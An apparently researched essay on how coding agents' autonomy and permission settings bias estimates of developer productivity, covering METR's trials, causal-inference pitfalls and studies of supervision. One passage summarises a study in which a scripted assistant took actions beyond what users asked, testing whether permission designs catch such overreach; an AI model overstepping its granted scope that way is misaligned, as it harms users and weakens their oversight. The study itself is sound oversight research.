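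METR measured the time spent by dividing the day into 10-minute windows and counting each window in which the person typed at least one message. It counted a window only once if the person was active in several sessions, so overlapping tasks were not added together. This method only approximates active human time. One short message counts as 10 minutes, but reading a finished change for 20 minutes without typing is not counted, and a series of clicks on approval prompts might not be either. The error could therefore differ between permission modes.

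The person with the highest factor ran an average of at least 2.32 main agents at once, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR thinks that running several agents at once may raise the factor substantially but says that the data can't establish a causal effect. Much of the pattern comes from that one person, who may also differ from the others in skill, tasks and other ways. METR also concluded that its earlier trial, in which developers did one task at a time, may have understated what AI can do.

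METR regards the factor as a soft upper bound on uplift, for several reasons:

- People use agents for work they would otherwise have skipped. This was true of 3.5 of the 8 pull requests that one employee examined, or about 47% of the estimated time without AI. If that work were worth nothing, a factor of 5 would shrink to about 2.7.
- The transcripts leave out the rest of the day. METR's example is a researcher who codes for four hours at a factor of 4 and spends four hours in meetings, for an overall factor of 2.5.
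- Staff usually do what they are good at, so they would have needed less time without AI than the generic engineer in the estimate.
- The AI model mostly overestimated. METR checked it against only 34 human estimates. On average it came within a factor of 2 to 3 of them, and its estimates were usually the longer ones.

Of these, the extra work seems most closely tied to autonomy. A developer with an idle agent and no urgent task for it will probably find it something to do, and that work counts as time saved even if nobody needed it.

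### Experiments that changed the degree of autonomy

In *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), 20 students worked with both GitHub Copilot, which then mainly suggested code and answered questions, and OpenHands, an agent that could edit files and run commands by itself. All already used Copilot regularly, and none had used a coding agent. Each student had 40 minutes with each tool, in random order, and did the same type of task with both, which was analyzing data from the web, adding a feature or fixing a bug.

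The students solved 25% of tasks correctly with Copilot and 60% with OpenHands. For correct solutions, the average user time, which Chen and colleagues counted as effort, was 25.1 minutes with Copilot and 12.5 with OpenHands. Including the time the agent spent working raised the OpenHands average to 27.9 minutes, so it saved no time overall.

The halving depends on how the study counted human time. It counted all the time from start to finish with Copilot, but with OpenHands it counted only the time between the agent's last action and its first response to the next message. Time a student spent watching the agent work therefore didn't count as effort, and one participant complained of "just kind of sitting there". If the students watched the whole time, the agent saved them no active time.

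The time comparison also covers only correct solutions. If each student attempted one task per tool, which fits the reported standard errors, there were about 5 correct solutions with Copilot and 12 with OpenHands. The OpenHands solutions include data analysis tasks that nobody solved with Copilot, so the two averages cover different sets of tasks.

The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of autonomy. The students could choose among several models in Copilot's chat, while OpenHands always ran Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the tools differed in their interfaces and capabilities. The large gain in correctness therefore reflects the combined effect of autonomy and these other differences.

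In *(Im)Paired Programming* (July 2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues randomly gave computer science students one of two assistants, both running GPT-4.1, and analyzed data from 54 students. One assistant was an agent that edited the student's code directly, with changes the student could accept or reject. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see the code and gave only general help and snippets of up to five lines. The students had up to 50 minutes to build a web version of a game resembling tic-tac-toe. They then answered 12 questions about their own code and had 20 minutes to extend it with only the chatbot to help them.

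Students with the agent finished the game faster and more accurately, but they understood their code much less well. The gap in understanding was more than 0.8 standard deviations, conventionally a large effect. When they had to extend the code, they did somewhat better than the chatbot group. This order reversed once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first version, so the agent group's advantage seems to have come from better starting code.

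The agent may have saved time on the first task but made later repairs slower. A study that stops timing when the code works would miss any such slowdown. Among students with the agent, those who accepted edits automatically tended to understand less. But students chose whether to do so, and those who cared less about the task may have been more likely to accept everything. The experiment itself varied what the assistant could see and do, which is a much larger change than switching permission modes.

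No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned developers to different permission modes of a coding agent, or to more or fewer approval prompts, while keeping the model the same. The closest experiments simulated an agent and used tasks outside programming.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) varied only how often people checked a simulated agent's work. The agent filled shopping carts, edited images or played a cooking game, always taking the same time and making the same kinds of errors. Each of the 48 participants sometimes checked only the final result and sometimes also checked at intermediate points, which Zhou and colleagues had chosen to minimize the expected time. The added checks cut the average time by 13.5%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds.

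The benefit of intermediate checks depended on when the agent made an error. They saved about 29% of the time after an early error, because the agent had less work to redo, but added 4.5% after a late one. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, and the checks would be less worthwhile with a more reliable agent. The result still gives some support to reviewing plans, because plans come before any of the work. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, so people also seem to disagree with the agent most often when reviewing plans.

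*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) came closest to randomizing the permission mode. Its 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised the same 18 scripted actions by a personal assistant, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action themselves. For another, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the participant. A third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money, choosing whether to allow each kind, forbid it or be asked each time.

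| Permission design | Prompts per person | Total time spent on permissions |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 142.1 seconds |
| Automated review | 10.0 | 120.0 seconds |
| Own rules | 10.9 | 128.8 seconds, including writing the rules |

Automated review removed 44% of the prompts but reduced the time spent on them by only 16%. Participants took about 8 seconds per prompt when they saw all of them and 12 seconds when they saw only those the model had referred to them. The remaining prompts included all seven excessive actions, so they probably needed more thought. If the same holds for coding agents, counting prompts will overstate how much attention an auto-approve mode saves.

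Most of the rules participants wrote (114 of 140) still required their approval each time. These participants then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Yan assigned the first participants to groups at random but later recruited people only for the group that wrote rules, so comparisons with that group are weaker than the comparison between the other two.

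## When the setting biases an estimate, and in which direction

The autonomy setting can distort an estimate of uplift in several ways, but it is a confounder in only some of them. In a randomized trial where people choose their own setting, the estimate may be unbiased but still mislead readers who treat it as a property of the model. In usage records, the estimate may be wrong even for the people in the data. Listing every result a developer could have had helps distinguish these cases.

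### One task, three potential outcomes

Statisticians call these results potential outcomes. Let Y(a, m) be the time a developer would need for a task, where a is 1 if she has AI and 0 if she doesn't, and m is the autonomy setting. The repair in the web shop had three potential outcomes, here in elapsed time:

Y(1, approve every command) = 45 minutes

Y(1, leave the agent alone) = 75 minutes

Y(0) = 90 minutes

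The last one needs no m, because without AI there is no agent to supervise. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* describes the same asymmetry in liver transplants. Donated livers differ in quality, so there is more than one version of receiving a transplant but only one version of not receiving one.

Researchers see only one of the three numbers. AI saves her 45 minutes under one setting and 15 under the other, so "the effect of AI" on this task depends on m. Standard methods assume that the effect has a single value. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) states the assumption as "There are no other versions of the treatment" and notes that treatments with complex components can violate it. A coding agent with six permission modes and an optional sandbox is surely such a treatment.

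VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, worked out what an estimate means when the assumption fails. In their main example, the treatment is surgery and the version is the surgeon who performs it. For a coding agent, the treatment is access to AI and the version is the autonomy setting. They also point out that the version can affect one outcome but not another. The web shop's code was the same under both settings, so a study of code quality there could have ignored the setting, but a study of speed could not.

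A version of a treatment is different from a covariate, which is a characteristic of the person treated. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (Knaeble, Lin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with surgery, where the patient's genes are a covariate and the surgeon's skill is a version of the treatment. Similarly, a developer's years of experience are a covariate, and her permission mode is a version. The two are easy to confuse because experienced developers tend to choose different modes from less experienced ones.

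Experience may also be an effect modifier, meaning that the size of a treatment's effect varies with it. It would be one if AI saved experts more time than novices under the same setting. But experts might also gain more only because they let the agent work alone while novices approve every step. VanderWeele and Hernan discuss a similar medical case. If Black and white patients receive the same form of ventilation and their survival differs, race may modify the effect of the ventilation, or hospitals may monitor one group less well, which amounts to a worse version of the treatment. The same two explanations are possible when an employer's novices gain little from an agent. Changing a default might be enough if the setting is the cause, but otherwise the novices may need training or a different tool.

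The autonomy setting becomes an effect modifier when the treatment is something other than access to AI, such as a newer model. A faster and more capable model may save little time for a developer whose approvals limit the pace of work, but a lot for one who lets the agent work without interruption.

### The weighted average

When researchers assign only access to AI, the result is an average over the settings that participants choose:

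average saving = sum over settings of (share of participants in the setting × their average saving)

Suppose manual approval cuts task time by 5% and auto-approve cuts it by 30%, and that all tasks would take equally long without AI. Two trials of the same model could then produce these results:

| Share of the AI group in auto-approve | Calculation | Average saving |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 20% | 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% | 10% |
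| 40% | 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% | 15% |

The saving in the second trial is 50% larger than in the first, and a reader who saw only the two averages might well attribute the difference to a better model.

Neither trial is biased. VanderWeele and Hernan prove that the ordinary estimate compares what would happen if everyone received the treatment, in whichever version each person would have ended up with, to what would happen if everyone received the control. Researchers don't need to know who received which version, as long as they rule out common causes of treatment and version. Assigning treatment by coin toss rules these out because nothing about a developer influences how the coin lands.

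The average saving is a biased estimate for people who auto-approve more or less often than the people in the trial. In the example, the average saving is 5% plus 25% times the share who auto-approve, so each additional 10 percentage points of auto-approve add 2.5 points to the saving. If a trial's participants auto-approve 20% of the time, its estimate is 5 points too low for a company whose developers auto-approve 40% of the time. Anthropic recorded roughly these rates for new and very experienced Claude Code users, respectively.

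The direction of the bias depends on which setting saves more time. In the web shop repair, approving every command saved more elapsed time, while leaving the agent alone saved more active human time. If a trial consisted of many such repairs and used auto-approve too little, the researchers would overstate the saving in elapsed time and understate the saving in active time.

The formula can also mislead because the 30% is the saving of people who chose auto-approve, and other people might not save as much. Suppose those who now approve by hand would save only 10% in auto-approve, perhaps because they maintain code in which late mistakes take long to repair. Moving everyone to auto-approve would then save 14% (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10%), which is more than the 10% they save now but less than half of the 30% one would expect from the auto-approve group's results.

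*Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (2019) states the general rule that when a treatment has several versions, an estimate of its effect can be interpreted causally only where those versions occur in the same proportions as in the sample. Its example is a study of "starting breastfeeding", in which some mothers continue for three months and others stop much sooner.

Other mixtures affect an average in the same way. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reweighted data from a METR trial to a different mix of tasks and developers, which raised the estimated speedup from about 6% to about 20%. The values used were deliberately chosen to favor high speedups, so the 20% is not an estimate of the true speedup, but it shows how far the mix alone can move the result.

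### Confounding when the setting does nothing

Observational data have no coin toss. Take 100 experts who each merge 10 changes a week into their project and 100 novices who each merge 5, and suppose that the permission mode has no effect on anyone. If 40% of the experts and 20% of the novices auto-approve, the numbers are:

| | Auto-approve | Manual approval |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Experts, 10 changes a week each | 40 | 60 |
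| Novices, 5 changes a week each | 20 | 80 |
| Average changes per person | 8.33 | 7.14 |

Here the researchers are trying to evaluate the approval mode itself, and expertise is again the confounder. Developers who auto-approve merge 17% more changes than those who approve by hand, although switching modes would change nobody's output. Two-thirds of the developers who auto-approve are experts, compared with 43% of those who approve by hand.

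Comparing experts with experts and novices with novices removes the gap, but only if the analysts know who is an expert. If they go by job title, and it misclassifies 20% of experts as novices and 20% of novices as experts, auto-approvers still lead by about 0.7 changes among the supposed experts and 0.9 among the supposed novices. The average gap falls from 1.2 changes to about 0.8, so a measure of skill that is right four times out of five removes only a third of the bias. This is a reason to be wary of studies that "control for experience" with one crude variable.

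The bias can also run the other way. If 20% of the experts and 40% of the novices auto-approved, perhaps because the experts maintained critical systems, auto-approvers would average 6.67 changes and the rest 7.86. The mode would appear to reduce output by 15%. In general, a comparison favors the setting that attracts more productive people or easier tasks. Experts seem to grant more autonomy, which would make auto-approve look better than it is, but developers also seem more willing to hand over demanding work in that mode, which would make it look worse. Without measuring both, it is hard to say which way a real comparison is biased.

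The setting can confound comparisons between models. Claude Code offers auto mode only with newer models, so any time the mode saves counts in those models' favor. Benchmarks have a similar problem with the harness. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the gains of 2 to 4 points that papers often present as meaningful progress between models.

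Employers can bias a comparison of AI users with non-users if they influence both whether developers have a coding agent and which autonomy setting they use. VanderWeele and Hernan give a similar example from medicine, in which a patient's health plan may influence both whether she has surgery and which surgeon performs it. Researchers then have to adjust for the plan even if it affects her health in no other way. In a hypothetical example with coding agents, half of all developers work for permissive companies, where 80% have an agent and use auto-approve. The other half work for strict companies, where 20% have an agent and approve everything by hand. All would be equally productive without AI, and the savings are again 30% with auto-approve and 5% with manual approval.

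Four-fifths of current AI users work for permissive companies, so a simple comparison with non-users gives a saving of 25% (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5%). This is the correct effect for developers who already have AI. But if the remaining developers received agents under their employers' present rules, the average saving across all developers would be 17.5%. The 25% figure would therefore overestimate the saving from a general rollout, even though productivity without AI was the same everywhere.

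### Splitting the AI group of a randomized trial

Participants chose their settings after random assignment, so randomization did not balance the people in auto-approve against the people in Manual. Comparing the two groups to find which setting worked best is therefore an observational study, even though the data come from a trial.

Suppose the 200 developers in the last table are the AI group in a trial, and neither AI nor the permission mode has any effect. The control group also has 100 experts and 100 novices, so it averages 7.5 changes a week.

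| Group | Average changes per person | Apparent effect of AI |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Control group | 7.50 | |
| Whole AI group | 7.50 | none |
| AI group, auto-approve only | 8.33 | 11% more output |
| AI group, manual approval only | 7.14 | 5% less output |

Comparing whole groups gives the right estimate. The split leads to two plausible but false conclusions, that AI helps people who trust it and that it slows down people who supervise it closely.

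Statisticians call this conditioning on a post-treatment variable. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021) explain it in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* with an imaginary trial of a civics class meant to raise voter turnout. To hold political interest constant, the researchers compare the uninterested students in each group. But the class has already interested the students who were open to politics. Those who took it and remain uninterested are the hardest to interest, whereas the uninterested students in the control group include many whom the class would have interested. The class can then appear to reduce turnout. The bias can be in either direction and of any size, and controlling for the variable in a regression causes the same problem as splitting the data.

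The mistake is common even among professional experimenters. Montgomery and colleagues found it in 46.7% of the 75 experimental studies they examined, which were published in three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014. *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026) identifies exceptions, in which researchers can estimate certain effects without adjusting for hidden common causes. A developer's choice of permission mode probably isn't one of them, because it depends on her skill, her caution and the task.

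A coding trial has a further difficulty because developers without AI have no permission mode, whereas civics students in both groups have some level of political interest. Researchers therefore can't identify the matching part of the control group unless they know which mode each developer would have used. They could ask everyone before assigning the groups, but Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) warn in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* that asking early can change how people respond to the treatment.

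METR's early-2025 trial contains a split of this type. Afterwards, developers described their use of AI as normal, as experimenting, or as using AI as much as possible. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports that AI slowed developers more if they had experimented or used it as much as they could. Heavy use may have caused the greater slowdown, or developers who had struggled with the tool may have been more inclined to call their use experimenting. METR listed this as a factor with an unclear effect, which seems right.

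In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly gave or withheld AI while developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. On average, AI impaired their understanding and brought no significant gain in speed. Random assignment supports that finding. Shen and Tamkin also found that participants who delegated all the coding gained some speed at the expense of learning the library. This second finding is plausible, but the same experiment provides weaker evidence for it because participants chose how much to delegate. Those who delegated everything may have cared less about the library from the start.

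Dropping participants who barely used the agent is another version of the same error, because the remaining AI users no longer match the full control group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers treat the effect of being assigned AI as the main result and separately report the effect of using it.

### Comparing trials from different years

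Researchers who want to know how fast AI is improving often compare an old trial with a new one. Random assignment guards against selection bias within each trial, but not between a 2025 trial and a 2026 trial, because developers weren't randomly assigned to a year.

METR's two trials are the best-known case. In the first, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The second began in August 2025 (METR, 2026). The 10 developers who returned took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

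Both the models and the way people used them had improved in between. *Agentic Much?* (2026) notes that developers in the first trial had used their agent interactively rather than autonomously. Agents such as Claude Code and Codex spread among open-source developers during 2025. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks for the same reason. Some worked on other things while the agent was running and found it hard to report their time. METR concludes that developers are probably sped up more than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

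Even perfect measurements wouldn't solve this, as a hypothetical pair of trials shows. An older model saves 5% under manual approval and 30% under auto-approve, and a newer one saves 10% and 50%. Between the trials, the share of developers who auto-approve rises from 20% to 60%.

| | 20% auto-approve | 60% auto-approve |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Older model | 10% saved | 20% saved |
| Newer model | 18% saved | 34% saved |

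The first trial would find 10% and the second 34%. Nobody would run the trials for the other two cells, so nobody could tell how much of the 24-point rise came from the model. Even the whole table would not give a single answer, because the new model adds 8 points with the old habits and 14 with the new habits, when people let it work alone. This dependence on the setting is called effect modification.

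The model may cause part of the change in habits, because developers loosen their settings when an agent makes fewer mistakes. An estimate of the total effect of a model's release should include that part, but an estimate of how much better the model does the same work under the same supervision should exclude it. Comparing two trials alone can't produce either estimate.

If looser settings raise savings, researchers who ignore the settings will overstate how much the models have improved. Selection may instead make estimates too low. METR suspects that its second trial missed the most active adopters of AI. If those developers also grant the most autonomy, auto-approve was underrepresented in the trial, and its estimate was too low for developers in general.

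*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had run such studies. One said that "comparison over time is very difficult", because six months later the same participants would be more used to the technology and would perform differently. The AI system can also change during a trial. Paskov and colleagues argue that if it changes for all participants at once, the comparison with the control group may stay valid, but it measures the effect of a changing system. This would apply to a trial of Claude Code that was under way when the default permission mode changed in August 2026.

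### The effect of AI as people really use it

Many researchers would accept all of this and see no reason to change their trials. They want to measure the effect of AI as people really use it, and there is a strong case for doing so. An employer who buys licenses for a large staff can't control how closely each person supervises the AI. A trial that forced everyone into one permission mode would measure a way of working that doesn't exist outside the trial. It would also take away a decision that developers may make well, and their judgment is part of what makes the tool useful. Someone who lets the agent run tests freely but checks every change to the database probably gets more from it than she would under any fixed rule.

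Medical researchers take such averages seriously. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* lists pragmatic trials, which test treatments under ordinary care, among the ways to make results apply more broadly. VanderWeele and Hernan defend averaging results across surgeons. A patient who can't choose her surgeon needs to know how surgery turns out in general, and a health service can't have its best surgeon perform every operation. Random assignment fully protects the average, even if no one records who operated. On this view, permission modes are no more of a problem than differences in how people write prompts.

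The argument is right for one purpose, which is estimating how this AI would affect people like the participants if they received it now, with their present habits, defaults and workplace rules. For that purpose, a trial that lets participants choose the setting is better than one that imposes a mode, and an employer with similar staff and rules can use the result directly.

Unlike the mix of surgeons in a country, which changes slowly because good surgeons are scarce, the mix of permission modes can change as soon as a vendor changes the default, as Anthropic did in August. An estimate from July 2026 may have been exactly right for developers who started in Manual but a poor guide to what the same people gained from the same model in September.

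The average also doesn't show whether people are using AI well. Suppose 80% of a trial's participants approve by hand and take 10% longer than they would without AI, while the other 20% auto-approve and take 30% less time. The researchers would correctly report that AI makes work take 2% longer. An employer might cancel the licenses on that basis, even though a different setting could have saved some of the staff a good deal of time. VanderWeele and Hernan make the general point that a claim that a treatment is better or worse on average always refers to the current way of assigning its versions. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI* reports a slowdown but states that this result does not rule out better ways to use the same tools in the same projects.

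Safety decisions often depend on how well people would perform a task with a model a few years after its release, once they had become better at using it. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed distinguished this from how well people use AI for the task today. A study that uses today's mix of autonomy settings measures only present performance. If people learn to delegate more and delegation helps them, a trial with today's novices will understate what the model eventually makes possible.

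Random assignment also doesn't ensure that a result will hold in a workplace with different rules. *When randomization is not enough*, a commentary on heart drug trials that reached different conclusions, argues that randomization makes the comparison within a trial fair but can't make conditions the same elsewhere. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* applies this to supervision, stating that results don't transfer to settings with a different intensity of oversight without further evidence. It also notes that existing reporting standards give no guidance on documenting how much autonomy the AI had, so readers often can't tell whether their own workplace is similar.

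Finally, taking part in a trial can change how people use AI. In METR's first trial, several developers said that participating had led them to overuse it. METR also asked developers to split larger jobs into tasks of at most two hours, which left little room for an agent to work alone for an afternoon. Developers who record their screens and are paid by the hour may also watch the agent more closely than usual. Even if participants choose their own autonomy settings, the average effect then reflects the mix of settings used in the trial rather than the mix used at work.

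## What randomized trials of coding tools fixed, recorded and left to participants

In a trial, researchers can assign an autonomy setting, let participants choose one and log the choice, or let them choose without recording it. None of the main trials of coding tools assigned a setting at random, and the tools in the earliest trials had almost no settings to assign. The trials differ considerably in what else they recorded, which affects how well readers can infer how closely participants supervised the AI.

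### Code completion

GitHub Copilot began as a tool that suggested code while a programmer typed. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) tested that version in a controlled trial. Programmers had to write an HTTP server, a program that answers requests from web browsers, as quickly as possible. Those with Copilot took 56% less time.

The autonomy setting could hardly vary in this trial because Copilot ran no commands and its suggestions had no effect until the programmer accepted them. Participants could still differ in how carefully they read suggestions, but the risk of reading carelessly was accepting a bad line of code, not having Copilot delete a database.

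Two workplace studies from the same period had similar limits on what the AI could do. Cui, Demirer and colleagues ran three field experiments with Copilot, and Google tested the AI features of its own internal tools. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* lists the results as 26% more output in the Copilot experiments and 21% less time in the Google study, and notes that Google's researchers did not report which model they used.

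The 26% figure comes from counting pull requests in ordinary work. METR objects to such counts because AI may lead developers to split the same work into smaller pieces. The objection is stronger for agents, since a developer can have an agent open a separate pull request for every small fix.

### METR's early-2025 trial

Between February and June 2025, 16 developers completed 246 tasks for METR in open-source projects that averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code. They knew the code well, having on average worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits (saved changes) to it.

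Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug reports and feature requests, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then tossed a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI. Developers could use it on 136 tasks and not on the other 110. The tasks averaged two hours.

METR randomized tasks rather than people, so each developer worked both with and without AI, and a difference in skill between two groups of developers can't explain the result. But METR didn't standardize how developers used AI. On tasks that allowed AI, they could choose any tool and any model, or do the whole task by hand.

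Most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a chat window and an agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR offered subscriptions and a short live training session, in which it checked that developers could use Cursor to edit files, accept the changes and return to an earlier version. Cursor's agent could also run any shell command and debug its own work without constant input. METR does not report in the main text of the paper whether developers let the agent run commands without approval or whether anyone used a sandbox.

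Developers reported how long they worked on each task, including time spent on changes after another developer reviewed the code. This measure is closer to active human time than to elapsed time, though those were nearly the same when a developer stayed at the screen throughout.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, after METR adjusted for difficulty. The unadjusted averages differ by 34%, but the developers' own forecasts indicated that the AI tasks happened to be somewhat harder. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

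That error is also a reason to distrust developers' reports about autonomy settings. Developers who did not notice that AI had slowed them down may misjudge whether turning off approvals has sped them up. Some of METR's participants found working with AI less effortful, which may be part of why they thought it was faster.

#### How closely the developers supervised

METR reports that developers used Cursor's agent or its chat in most of the AI tasks. This combines two very different ways of working, so it's unclear in what share of tasks an agent did the editing. In 16.4% of the AI tasks with labeled screen recordings, developers didn't use AI at all. Some had little faith in the agent for work they knew well. One wrote that on a specialized part of the code he maintained, "there is no way agent mode can do better than me".

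METR's staff labeled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about 10 seconds and kept 84 hours, from 74 tasks, after removing recordings with faults, cheating or a large mismatch with the reported time. In the 44 of these tasks that allowed AI, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. For a two-hour task, that is about 11 minutes of review and cleanup and 5 of waiting. The eight broad labels include prompting, waiting and reviewing, but not approving an action, so time spent on permission prompts must be counted under one or more of these labels.

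These shares allow a rough estimate of how much time a looser setting could have saved. If they hold for the whole trial and the developers had never waited for AI, the tasks would have taken 14% longer than without AI, instead of 19% (1.19 × 0.96 = 1.14). If the developers had also stopped reviewing and cleaning up the output, the tasks would still have taken about 4% longer (1.19 × 0.87 = 1.04), and some of the unreviewed code would have needed repair later.

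Approvals alone therefore probably don't explain the slowdown. But more autonomy might also have let developers do a second task while the agent worked, or hand over work they still did by hand, and the calculation leaves out both. It may also miss some waiting, because developers were idle for a somewhat larger share of their time when they could use AI, and an idle screen can mean someone has walked away from a running agent.

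In other respects, developers supervised the AI closely. Three-quarters reported that they read every line of AI-generated code, and 56% often had to make major changes to it. The 13 who used subscriptions from METR accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Claude Code users in 2026 approved well over 90% of permission prompts, but the two rates measure different decisions, since a developer can let an agent run a command and later discard all the code it wrote.

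One participant in METR's trial "wasted at least an hour" trying to get AI to solve a problem, then reverted every change and solved it himself. METR had asked developers to keep tasks under about two hours, so a single failure like this could take more time than all the permission prompts in a task. Careful review didn't prevent this, because he could judge the code only after the AI had written it.

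#### Experience with the tools

Almost all the developers (93%) had used AI tools such as ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor. AI slowed those with Cursor experience about as much as the rest, and METR found no clear sign of learning over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. METR still considers it plausible that developers with much more experience would be faster with AI.

Fifty hours may be too short for supervision habits to change. In Anthropic's records of Claude Code, the share of fully auto-approved sessions was still higher among people with hundreds of sessions than among those with dozens. A trial in which most participants were new to the editor, knew their projects well and read every line probably measured AI under close supervision. It provides little information about what the same models could do for someone who had learned to delegate.

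METR had some early evidence on the other extreme, where agents worked with no person involved. Agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often implement the core of tasks from several of the same projects, but they usually left out documentation, tests or required formatting. A developer might have let the agent write the core and finished the rest herself. Whether that would have been faster than working by hand depends on how long it takes to bring the agent's nearly finished code up to a high standard, which could easily be longer than it sounds.

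A reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, estimated how much the result might vary across repeated trials. If average effects varied between trials as much as they do in medicine and economics, 95% of results would lie between a 55% fall in task time and a 193% rise. The probability of a slowdown would be between 66% and 79%. The interval depends heavily on the comparison with other fields, and the autonomy setting is only one of many things that could vary between trials. Still, two well-run trials of the same tools could plausibly reach opposite conclusions.

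### METR's late-2025 trial

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. The method was nearly the same as in the first trial. Developers described each task in advance, a random draw determined whether they could use AI for it, and they recorded how long it took.

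The estimated savings were 18% for the 10 returning developers and 4% for the new ones, and both intervals include zero. Agents had become more common since the first trial, and some developers ran several at once, so they had more ways to delegate than before. The published account doesn't mention permission modes, sandboxes or screen recordings, so readers have less information about what the developers did than in the first trial.

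#### Missing tasks

Developers chose which tasks to submit, and each submitted task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. One developer admitted that he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20 by hand. If he had submitted one, he would have had a 50% chance of having to do it by hand.

In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks that would take equally long without AI:

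| | Tasks she has | Tasks she submits |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| AI saves 5% | 7 | 7 |
| AI saves 60% | 3 | 0 |
| Average saving | 21.5% | 5% |

A trial of her submitted tasks would correctly find that AI saves 5% on them, but that figure would be a poor guide to her ordinary work. If every developer in a trial had these ten tasks and 40% of them held back the last three, roughly the share that METR's survey suggests, the trial would find a saving of about 16%. The error is smaller here because most developers still submit everything, which is why METR thinks the bias has limits.

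This selection probably also affects which autonomy settings appear in the data. When AI cuts a task from 20 hours to 2, the agent must be doing most of the work, and the developer can't be following every step at her own pace. If developers mainly withheld such tasks, the remaining tasks involved closer supervision than their usual work. METR's data can't confirm this, because nobody recorded the autonomy setting for either kind of task.

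#### Missing people

Some developers declined to take part. A growing share didn't want to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour and on tasks they chose themselves. One developer from the first trial wrote of being "torn" between helping the research and using AI. The cut in pay also meant that developers gave up less money by refusing, but METR attributes most of the change to higher expectations of AI.

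METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the true speedup, on the assumption that the people and tasks missing from the trial benefit more from AI. Developers may only expect them to benefit more, and in the first trial expectations were off by more than 40 percentage points. METR is still probably right, because a developer who has watched an agent finish a 20-hour task in 2 hours has better evidence than a forecast. But nobody can infer the size of the missing speedup from how strongly developers refuse to work without AI.

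Ten of the original 16 developers returned, and the six who did not may have been the ones AI helped most. The change from tasks taking 19% longer with AI to taking 18% less time therefore compares two different groups, in addition to any change in models or habits.

#### Abandoned tasks

Some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. This undermines the comparison more than holding tasks back does, because it happens after random assignment and makes the two groups of tasks unequal.

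Suppose that AI halves the time of every task, and that the AI group and the no-AI group each contain one task that takes an hour by hand and one that takes five. The average time is 1.5 hours with AI and 3 hours without it. If the developer abandons the five-hour task in the no-AI group, that group's average falls to 1 hour, and AI appears to make work take 50% longer. Adjusting for the forecast length of each task, as METR did in the first trial, would remove most of this error, but it would not help with a task that nobody had expected to be long.

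#### Time that overlaps

Agents also made task times ambiguous, because participants who worked on something else while an agent ran could report either their own working time or the total elapsed time. For example, the developer who went to a meeting during the web shop repair could report her own 20 minutes or the full 75 minutes. The job would have taken 90 minutes by hand, so AI would appear to have saved 78% of the time by the first measure and 17% by the second.

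Developers who let a tool run unattended must choose whether to report the time they spent working or the total time that elapsed. For a developer who approves every command and watches the screen, the two are the same. The measurement is therefore least reliable for those who grant the most autonomy. METR judges this problem less severe than the absence of some people and tasks from the study. Only some developers reported it, but it will affect more of them as unattended runs become common, unless researchers tell participants which time to report.

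Some developers also told METR that they chose different kinds of tasks when they had an agent, picking work that suited it. Some said the quality of their work differed with AI, for instance in the amount of documentation or the number of tests. When quality differs, time saved doesn't fully measure the benefit of AI, because an agent that writes tests the developer would have skipped may take longer and still produce a better result.

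### METR's November 2026 pilot

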